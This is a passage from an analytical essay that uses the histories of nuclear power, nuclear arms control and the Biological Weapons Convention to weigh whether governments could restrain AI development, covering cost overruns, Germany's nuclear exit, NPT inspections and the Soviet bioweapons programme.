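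These countries mostly repeated a few designs. In 1984 South Korea chose a single standard reactor, which one state-owned company then built repeatedly. China started with imported French technology and gradually replaced foreign parts with domestic ones at about half the price. The United States had four competing manufacturers, dozens of designs and many separate buyers. Pielke calls the American outcome a policy choice, but only part of what he describes counts as suppression, because failing to standardise an industry is different from trying to restrain it.

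Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, tried to measure that part. They first checked whether repetition had lowered costs in the United States. Across 107 American plants, costs more than doubled each time the industry's total capacity doubled. For three of the four most frequently built standard designs, the first plant was the cheapest. Standard designs alone were evidently not enough to lower costs, though plants of the same design still differed in many details.

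Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of one common type of plant into 61 items for the years 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase in cost over that period. Some of this came from engineers revising designs to meet new safety rules, but much came from badly organised building sites. Workers were unproductive for about 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools, materials or another crew.

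The team also examined the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The team attributed about 30% of the increase to safety inspectors and procedures that directly interfered with construction, and another 30% to research and redesign. Most of the rest came from worsening performance on site for other reasons, such as low morale.

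The 30% for direct safety interference probably understates the total effect of regulation, because the redesigns were partly for safety and constantly changing rules may also have hurt morale. The figure also covers only the direct costs of a building that accounted for 3–4% of a plant's cost. The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) applies it to whole plants built between 1976 and 1988, which goes beyond the evidence. The article also cites a much larger estimate from a 1980 study, that new regulation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s raised the cost of a plant by 176%. Safety rules clearly mattered, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much they contributed.

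### How a changed rule multiplies the cost

A new rule costs much more if it takes effect when a plant is half built. The builder may have to tear out finished work. Other crews have to wait while engineers redesign the parts the rule affects, and interest accumulates the whole time.

Suppose a utility builds a $5 billion reactor over five years. It borrows $1 billion at the start of each year, at 10% interest, and repays nothing until the reactor opens. By then the first billion has grown to $1.61 billion and the last to $1.10 billion, and the utility owes $6.72 billion in total.

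Now suppose that after three years the regulator requires stronger supports for the pipes. The builder spends three years replacing them, at $200 million a year, and then needs two more years to finish the plant. The overnight cost rises by only 12%, to $5.6 billion, but the debt on opening day rises by 35%, to $9.05 billion. Of the extra $2.34 billion, $600 million paid for the supports and $1.74 billion is interest.

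At an interest rate of 15%, the same delay would add $3.8 billion. Regulation and high interest rates each make the other more damaging, so the total cannot be divided neatly between them. A utility that slows construction because it no longer needs the electricity pays for the delay in the same way. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that interest made up about 35% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% of the cost of those begun a decade later.

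A government can therefore hold back a technology without banning it by making the cost and completion date of projects too uncertain for investors. The effect is strongest for projects that take many years and earn nothing until they are finished. Training a frontier model takes months, so a similar interruption would cost less in interest, though companies would still have to pay for their idle chips.

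### The German exit

Germany is a clearer case of suppression, because its government closed working reactors by law. Nuclear plants supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity before 2011. Protests against them had begun in the 1970s, and in 1986 fallout from the reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, reached much of Germany. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998, banned new reactors and negotiated the closure of the existing ones by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the lives of the newest reactors into the 2030s.

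In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down. About 250,000 people protested across Germany in the following weeks. The government took eight of the country's seventeen reactors offline and by May had returned to the 2022 deadline. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what the first ten closures cost. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of demand, fuel prices, weather and power-plant output from 2010 to 2017, then used it to predict how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open.

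They estimate that the closures removed 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year, 38% of what the reactors would otherwise have produced. Hard coal plants replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of this, extra net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. Carbon dioxide emissions from power generation rose by 13%. Air pollution from the extra coal and gas killed more than 1,100 people a year, and the total social cost was about $12 billion a year. This was far more than even the largest estimates of what Germany saved by reducing accident risk and nuclear waste.

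In the published version, Jarvis and colleagues lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Most of that is still the cost of deaths from air pollution, so the earlier count of deaths may be too high as well. WePlanet (2026), a group that campaigns for nuclear power, estimates that the extra coal caused 24,000 premature deaths. The estimates differ partly because WePlanet counts all seventeen closures and assumes that coal replaced nearly all the lost output until 2023. The harm from the exit also depends on how much wind and solar power Germany would have built without it. But Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase* that coal and imports still filled most of the gap when Jarvis and colleagues allowed for faster growth in renewables.

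Despite these costs, 81% of residents supported the exit in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that people notice a nuclear accident but can rarely trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station. If he is right, the exit lasted partly because its costs were hard to see. Restraint on AI might be harder to sustain, since investors would see their losses immediately in share prices.

The reactors' owners had some protection too. Annual operating profits from nuclear plants fell by $1.6 billion, or 35%, but the four companies that owned them also owned many coal and gas plants. Nationwide, profits from hard coal and from lignite, a softer and dirtier coal, rose by about $700 million. The government had also planned to tax nuclear fuel heavily if the reactors stayed open. A company that sells only AI would have no comparable protection.

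### Restraint without an agreement

No treaty limited the number of reactors. International diplomacy tried to spread nuclear electricity while preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Each country made its own decisions about power stations, and the global slowdown was the combined result. Germany's government suppressed nuclear power at home by closing reactors while China, India and Russia were building them.

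In 2005 the US Congress tried to revive the industry with tax credits, loan guarantees and insurance against regulatory delay. By late 2008 companies had announced up to 30 new reactors, but they shelved most of them after natural gas became cheaper. Only two opened, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024, and they cost a total of about $35 billion.

Existing plants struggled too, and owners permanently closed thirteen American reactors between 2013 and April 2022. Seven could not compete in their regional electricity markets, three needed expensive repairs, and the other three closed under agreements with state regulators. One of the thirteen was the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which shut in 2019 although its licence ran until 2034 (Physics Today). For these years, the Mechanize essay's explanation is largely right.

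The availability of substitutes explains Germany's nuclear exit less well. Countries that wanted to avoid importing fossil fuels, including Germany, had a strong reason to keep building reactors. In early 2022 Russia supplied 55% of Germany's natural gas and more than half of its hard coal. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the German government still reaffirmed the closure of the last three reactors. Substitutes made the exit affordable, but they don't explain why Germany chose it when other importers did not.

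Nuclear power also lacks the rivalry central to the race argument. A reactor in France does not put Germany at a disadvantage, and Germany can even buy the electricity. In a working paper, Jarvis and colleagues estimated that Germany's nuclear exit raised its wholesale electricity prices by only 3.9%. The case therefore shows that governments and voters can resist commercial pressure, but it offers little evidence about whether they would hold back if a rival's success threatened their security.

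### The revival of 2025 and 2026

American demand for electricity is growing again, partly because of data centres for AI. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear energy. One of them set a goal of having ten new large reactors under construction by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has since issued some regulations and proposed others to make new designs easier to approve. In March 2026 it approved construction of a reactor in Wyoming designed by TerraPower.

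Owners also plan to restart three closed reactors, in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Iowa. The World Nuclear Association's *United States of America* gives 2027 as the expected restart date for the Michigan plant, Palisades, which would be the first to restart after its owner had begun to decommission it. AI companies are paying for the other two restarts through long-term power purchases. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy power for 20 years from the surviving Three Mile Island reactor, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, and Google agreed in 2025 to buy power for 25 years from the Iowa plant.

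Other governments have changed course. South Korea had put its planned nuclear exit on hold by 2022. In 2025 Belgium repealed its phase-out law, and Japan dropped its stated aim of depending on nuclear power as little as possible. Taiwan, by contrast, closed its last reactor in May 2025. Most of those who voted in a referendum that August wanted to consider restarting it, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

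Higher demand has weakened the restraint, but it has done so quickly only where usable plants already exist. American companies have planned or proposed about a dozen new reactors, and the Congressional Research Service expects their fate to depend largely on how they compete with gas and renewables and on how fast demand grows. If regulation had been the only obstacle, easing it should bring a rush of firm orders, and it is too early to rule that out.

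Years without construction have also made reactors harder to build. Pielke cites a US Department of Energy report that attributes Vogtle's overruns partly to inexperienced workers, because the country had barely built a reactor in 30 years. Builders and suppliers have to relearn the work, so the delay can outlast its original causes. A pause in AI development would probably be much easier to reverse if companies kept their data centres, staff and model weights, because they could resume training within weeks.

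## Nuclear weapons: a treaty with inspections

States compete over nuclear weapons in a way they don't over power stations. A state without the weapons may have to give way to a neighbour that has them, so every state has a reason to match its rivals. But owning them earns no profit, so this case is mostly evidence about whether governments can resist military pressure.

Governments have tried two approaches to controlling nuclear technology. In 1946 the United Nations debated a plan to put it under international ownership, but the plan failed within the year. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is still in force, left the technology with individual states and provided for inspections of how they used it.

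### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the State Department. They assumed that inspections would not be enough if governments kept their own nuclear plants. The report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and other plants with military uses (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). States could still run power stations on fuel that the authority supplied. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would gain a great advantage if the system collapsed.

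Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, changed it considerably. In his version, private companies would keep most mining and refining. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no great power could veto it in the Security Council. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end.

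The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

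Soviet leaders had reasons to refuse even if they believed the offer was sincere. Inspectors would have learned where the Soviet atomic plants were, and American bombers could then have attacked the plants. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its research and its uranium reserves, and that the plan required it to show both at once. The United States and its allies also dominated the United Nations. But historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan, because he had already committed to building a bomb.

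Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. American support was weak too. Many officials expected their monopoly to last for years, partly because they thought the Soviet Union had too little good uranium. Baruch put much of his effort into abolishing the veto, but the veto hardly mattered, since the other powers could go to war against a violator whatever the Security Council decided.

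They also draw a more hopeful lesson, that a frightening technology can turn a radical proposal into official policy within months, although the support may be insincere and may not last. They warn that this is a single case and differs from AI in important ways. For example, governments controlled all the early atomic work, whereas private companies lead AI development.

### The bargain of 1968

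The Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT, required much less of the great powers. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return they get access to civil nuclear technology. Nearly every state has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did. A member can leave on three months' notice.

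*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them argues that the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading further. In 1946 the United States had been asking the Soviet Union, its only serious rival, not to build nuclear weapons, but by 1968 both were asking other countries not to build them.

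### How governments enforce it

The treaty works mainly by controlling materials. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, and weapons designers want about 90%. Enriching uranium to 4% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%, so a plant that makes reactor fuel could also make material for bombs. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical plant can separate it from the used fuel.

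The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, audits these materials. Each state declares what it has and where. Inspectors measure samples, seal containers, install cameras and compare the records with what they find. The agency aims to detect the loss of any amount from which a state might make one bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material is ready for use in a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss within about a month.

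Accounting for nuclear material has limits even at sites a state has declared. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its instruments are accurate to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

An agreement also needs a response to violations. *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, a paper from the nuclear security foundation NTI, lists three things that help sustain an agreement: the ability to detect a significant violation, timely detection, and the response. The IAEA can only report a violation, so any penalty has to come from governments, which have several other tools besides inspection.

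Governments also try to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling exports. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree not to sell certain equipment and materials unless the buyer accepts inspections. These controls make a weapons programme slower and easier to notice, but they do not stop a determined buyer. Pakistan assembled an enrichment programme from stolen designs and parts bought in Europe.

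Alliances reduce the demand for nuclear weapons. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and its European allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. These countries can rely on that promise instead of building their own bomb, but the United States can withdraw it. When South Korea tried to buy a French plant for separating plutonium in the 1970s, American officials threatened the whole relationship, and South Korea cancelled the purchase.

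The harshest tools are sanctions and force. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Syria never rebuilt its reactor. Iraq responded by expanding its secret programme, so an attack can destroy a reactor and still make a government more determined to have a bomb.

### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. By 1975 there were about seven, counting India, which had tested only one device, and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Today there are nine: the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

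Today's total is 6 to 16 states below Kennedy's range, but the treaty does not deserve credit for the whole difference. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to stress the danger. Many countries that could have built a bomb also had no strong wish for one, so they gave up little by joining, like the countries in the earlier example that signed a treaty against cargo submarines nobody wanted.

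Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the treaty's effect from this selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They compared which members and non-members pursued nuclear weapons each year. Because willing states join first, they adjusted for each state's willingness to join, which they estimated from its record of joining other treaties. Even after this adjustment, states that had ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

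Their explanation, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, is partly that inspections reduce uncertainty about what other states are doing and so make cheating more costly. They also think the treaty influences politics within member states. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.)

The adjustment is sensible but may not be enough. A government's readiness to sign treaties on trade or human rights is a rough guide to whether it secretly wants a bomb. Nearly every state has joined the treaty, which leaves few non-members for comparison, and India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out because they wanted to keep the option of having nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 quantitative studies of the question, with varying results,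 and examines whether statistics can answer it at all. The treaty probably prevented some weapons programmes, but nobody knows how many.

### States that stopped and states that cheated

Individual countries' decisions give some idea of what the treaty added. Sweden worked on a bomb after the Second World War and by the mid-1960s could probably have built one within several years. But its military had come to prefer spending the money on conventional forces, many voters and politicians opposed the bomb, and Swedish planners increasingly expected American help in a war with the Soviet Union. By the time Sweden signed the NPT in 1968, its leaders had mostly decided against building a bomb, but the treaty reassured them that their neighbours would not build one.

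South Africa went much further, building six bombs in secret and then taking them apart around 1990. At the time, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the white government was preparing to give up power. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and revealed in 1993 that it had built the bombs. Inspectors then checked its records against the remaining uranium. The treaty did not cause South Africa to disarm, but it gave the country a way to prove that it had. No other state has given up nuclear weapons that it built itself.

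Iraq exposed a serious weakness in the inspections. It belonged to the treaty throughout the 1980s, and inspectors regularly accounted for the fuel at its declared research centre while Iraqi engineers worked on enrichment in undeclared buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter. The scale of the programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but states can decline to sign it.

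North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but delayed inspections until 1992. Inspectors then found that it had probably separated more plutonium than it admitted. An agreement with the United States froze its plutonium programme from 1994, but broke down in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

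CSIS notes that no country except North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty, and that no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This is a strong record, but North Korea fits it only because it withdrew before it had a proven weapon, and it made some of its plutonium while still a member. Inspectors gave more than ten years' warning, but other governments did not find a response that worked.

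### Why inspections are hard to agree on

Inspections can reveal cheating, but rival states rarely use them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that an inspector who looks closely enough to rule out a secret weapon also learns other things, such as where the air defences are or how few shells are in the depot. The inspected state then has to worry that its rival will use this knowledge in a war.

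They set this out in a mathematical model. One state could secretly build a weapon, and the other rewards it for not doing so. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the state will comply if

(p + (1 − p)q) × R ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and q is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. R is the reward that a cheat loses if caught, G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of the effort.

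If p = 0.1, R = 100, G = 600 and k = 5, the right-hand side is 55, so q must be at least 0.5. Inspectors then need at least an even chance of catching a cheat. If the weapon is quicker to build and p rises to 0.15, q must be at least 0.82.

There is also an upper limit on q. Suppose that, once q passes 0.7, inspectors learn so much that their government gains more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. A deal is then possible for the slower weapon, with q anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, but not for the faster one, because inspections strict enough to deter cheating would be too dangerous to accept.

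In the model, distrust alone does not prevent agreement. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, by making the inspections strict enough.

Iraq in the 1990s is the most striking of their cases. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 and would have gained much by proving it. But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. The Iraqi office responsible for hiding weapons also handled Saddam's personal security. Saddam obstructed inspections of that office and of his palaces. American officials took this as evidence of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

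Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or aircraft. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles after the Americans gave up a demand to inspect any site at any time. The two countries agreed to narrower inspections instead, with a sensor at a missile factory that could detect banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

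Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem is therefore important, but inspections were not necessarily the main obstacle every time. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be open to a deal. The Baruch Plan is a good example, since by mid-1946 neither government was seriously prepared to give up the bomb. NIPP (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, sees the weakness in enforcement. It argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to keep the agreement and the negotiations going.

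The NPT avoids part of the problem because its inspectors work for an international agency and mostly visit civil reactors and fuel plants, where there are few military secrets. The 2015 agreement with Iran similarly combined thorough monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants with little access to military bases. Inspecting AI data centres might be similarly tolerable where the work is purely commercial, but much less so where the same machines serve an army or intelligence agency.

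### Iran and the treaties in 2026

Iran is now an example of the conflict between transparency and security. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, while it was a member of the treaty and inspectors were still working there. Attackers hit nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

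Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025. It has also refused access to an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared that year, and the IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about the plant, Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency's last estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium, from 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms. At the 60% enrichment Iran had reached, that amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency can no longer establish how much highly enriched uranium Iran has or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

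Iran's government calls routine inspection under attack "irrational", according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). It has also objected to an American reward for information about its nuclear programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). In the quarter before November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Iran may well be hiding something, since it had little civil use for uranium enriched to 60%. But a government with nothing to hide would also be wary of showing its attackers what had survived, as Saddam was, so outsiders cannot tell from the refusal alone whether Iran is hiding something.

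The dispute also spread to the treaty's review conference in New York, where diplomats from 130 states failed to agree on a final document after four weeks of talks ending on 22 May 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference's president called the outcome "disastrous". It was the third review conference in a row to fail.

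In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) thinks review conferences should stop concentrating on regional disputes, which also prevented agreement on a final document in 2015 and 2022. The treaty's obligations do not depend on such a document, and members still expressed general support for the treaty. The failures are a sign of how little the members can now agree on, but Iran's missing uranium is a more direct threat.

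No binding agreement now caps the nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, which have the largest arsenals. New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

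### Who gave up what

Sceptics can point out that the great powers kept their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union went from fewer than 20 bombs between them in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. The world total reached about 70,000 in the 1980s and has since fallen to around 12,000, still enough to destroy both countries. Most of the reductions came after the Cold War had ended and the rivalry had eased. No treaty has led any of the five recognised nuclear powers to disarm.

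Optimists can answer that most of the states able to build a bomb have not built one. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, cited estimates that 40 or more countries knew how to. Germany, Japan and many others have left that ability unused for more than fifty years, much longer than any delay so far proposed for AI.

Both accounts are accurate, but they describe different countries. For AI, the United States and China are in the position of the nuclear powers, not of Sweden. The NPT is good evidence that leading states can work together to keep a dangerous technology from spreading, but much weaker evidence that they can agree to stop developing it themselves.

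The case also does not clearly refute technological determinism by the fifty-year test suggested earlier. Germany and Japan could rely on their alliances with the United States instead of building nuclear weapons. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea felt seriously threatened, doubted that anyone else would protect them, and built them. Taiwan comes closest to a counterexample. It faces a nuclear-armed rival and has had no formal American guarantee since 1980, yet it closed its secret programme under American pressure in 1988. But that was less than forty years ago, and Taiwan still hopes for American help.

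Nuclear weapons may also be easier to limit than AI because their value levels off. Once a state can retaliate after any attack, another thousand warheads add little to its security, so rivals can accept a limit on warheads without fearing defeat. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being an advantage.

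## Biological weapons: a ban without inspections

Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms, or the poisons that living things make, to harm people, animals or crops. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans them for every member, including the great powers, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons. But the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

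### Why the United States gave them up

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, after the United States had spent 25 years developing them. He extended the ban to toxins in February 1970. Over the next three years the military destroyed its entire stockpile, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, though research on defences continued.

One reason Nixon gave for renouncing biological weapons was that they were unpredictable. A disease takes days to act, depends on the weather and can spread to the attacker's own side. The United States also had a substitute, because its nuclear weapons could deter an attack. Some advisers worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Protests over chemical weapons and the Vietnam War added political pressure.

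The United States therefore gave up weapons that worked but that it did not badly need. It did so more than two years before the convention opened for signature, so the convention cannot have caused the decision.

### What the convention forbids

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons, or to help anyone else get them. They also promise to destroy any they have. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned only the weapons' use. The convention entered into force in 1975 and now has 189 members.

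The ban depends on purpose, so the same sample can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another. A laboratory may keep dangerous organisms for a peaceful or protective purpose, such as testing a vaccine, if the types and amounts fit that purpose.

A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention's annual budget was just over $2.1 million, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022), an introduction by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). That is about $11,000 per member.

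### The Soviet programme

At about the time of Nixon's speech, the Soviet government decided to build a large biological weapons programme around powerful new biotechnologies (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). From the mid-1970s, much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that was officially a civilian drug maker.

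Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military institutes and 47 sites outside the armed forces. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, put the total staff at about 70,000, of whom 40,000 worked for Biopreparat. The staff figures come from one defector and include many technicians and support workers. Even a quarter of that total would be a large workforce to hide for nearly two decades.

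The Soviet motive is still unclear. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas could not establish the programme's purpose or intended targets in their 2012 history, which the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises. They did find that in the late 1960s the United States secretly fed the Soviet Union false hints of a hidden American biological weapons programme. This may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans never really stopped. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to prove that it had stopped.

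### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax, normally a disease of livestock, killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. It had escaped from Compound 19, a military site in the city, after maintenance workers failed to replace a filter, but officials blamed contaminated meat. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

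Rumours reached the West within months. In October 1979, a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported an accident. American analysts then re-examined satellite images from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). In early 1980, the United States publicly blamed a lethal biological agent for the outbreak.

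The accusation was correct, but the United States could not prove it. Foreigners were not allowed into the city, anthrax occurred naturally in the region, and cattle had died too. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to review the evidence, and he was sceptical. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present the meat explanation in the United States and called it "completely plausible and consistent" with current knowledge.

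Proof came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992) reported that he told a newspaper in May 1992 that the KGB had privately admitted "our military development was the cause" of the epidemic. He had believed the military then scrapped the laboratories, but it had only moved them to another region.

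Meselson changed his mind after his team was able to visit in 1992 and 1993. The team reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site. Experts still disagreed about whether the leak itself proved a violation. Meselson estimated that the release was small enough to have come from defensive research, which the convention permits. American weapons experts thought it must have been far larger, and Alibek said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

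### How the programme came to light

Western governments learned about the wider programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme's size. The American and British ambassadors protested privately in May 1990. Soviet documents published by Hoffman (2010) in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* show that officials decided to keep up the concealment. That summer they prepared a statement for their foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to give his American counterpart: "We have no biological weapons."

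British and American experts visited part of the complex in January 1991 and left more suspicious. In April 1992 Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered it to stop. Russia has since gone back to denying that the programme existed. Outsiders still cannot enter the main military laboratories, so they cannot tell whether all the work stopped.

The Soviet Union faced few consequences for cheating, even after Pasechnik's defection. President Bush did not raise the subject when he met Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1989, a few weeks after the Berlin Wall fell. They had urgent matters to discuss, including the future of Germany, and a public accusation could have damaged those talks. Inspectors might have exposed the programme years earlier, but other governments would still have had to decide how much to risk by acting on the evidence.

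### Why inspections are harder for biology

Nuclear inspectors keep track of materials that only a few kinds of facility can make. That accounting does not work for organisms because they multiply, so an inspector who records every sample in a laboratory today knows little about how much the laboratory will hold next month. Weapons work can also fit into a small site and use ordinary equipment. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq made biological weapons at the kind of plant that produces animal feed.

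Even an inspector in the right building might not recognise a violation, because defensive research can require the same organisms and equipment as weapons research. openDemocracy points out that the convention permits defensive research, so secret military work on such organisms does not by itself prove that a state is breaking it.

In 1995 members of the convention began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. States would declare certain sites, inspectors would visit some of them, and members could request an investigation of a suspicious one. By July 2001 more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part wanted to base an agreement on the chairman's draft, according to *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* by Pearson, Dando and Sims. On 25 July the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed.

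The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave his reasons in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (USINFO, 2001). He said the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Governments would declare only some of their sites, and inspectors would visit only some of those.

Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites and inspectors visit 20 a year. If they chose at random from all the sites, each would have a 0.2% chance of a visit in any year, or about 4% over twenty years. But they would choose only from declared sites, and a government hiding a weapons laboratory would not declare it.

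Mahley also thought that visits would endanger companies' trade secrets and American work on biological defence. He said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful or complete information. This problem is harder than the one with military inspections, because closer inspection would still increase the risk to the inspected state but might never provide enough assurance to justify it.

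His argument is strong against routine visits but weaker against the draft as a whole, because a cheat would have had to worry that a defector's tip might lead to an investigation. The 1991 visits to Soviet sites suggest that experts who know where to look can learn something even when the host doesn't cooperate.

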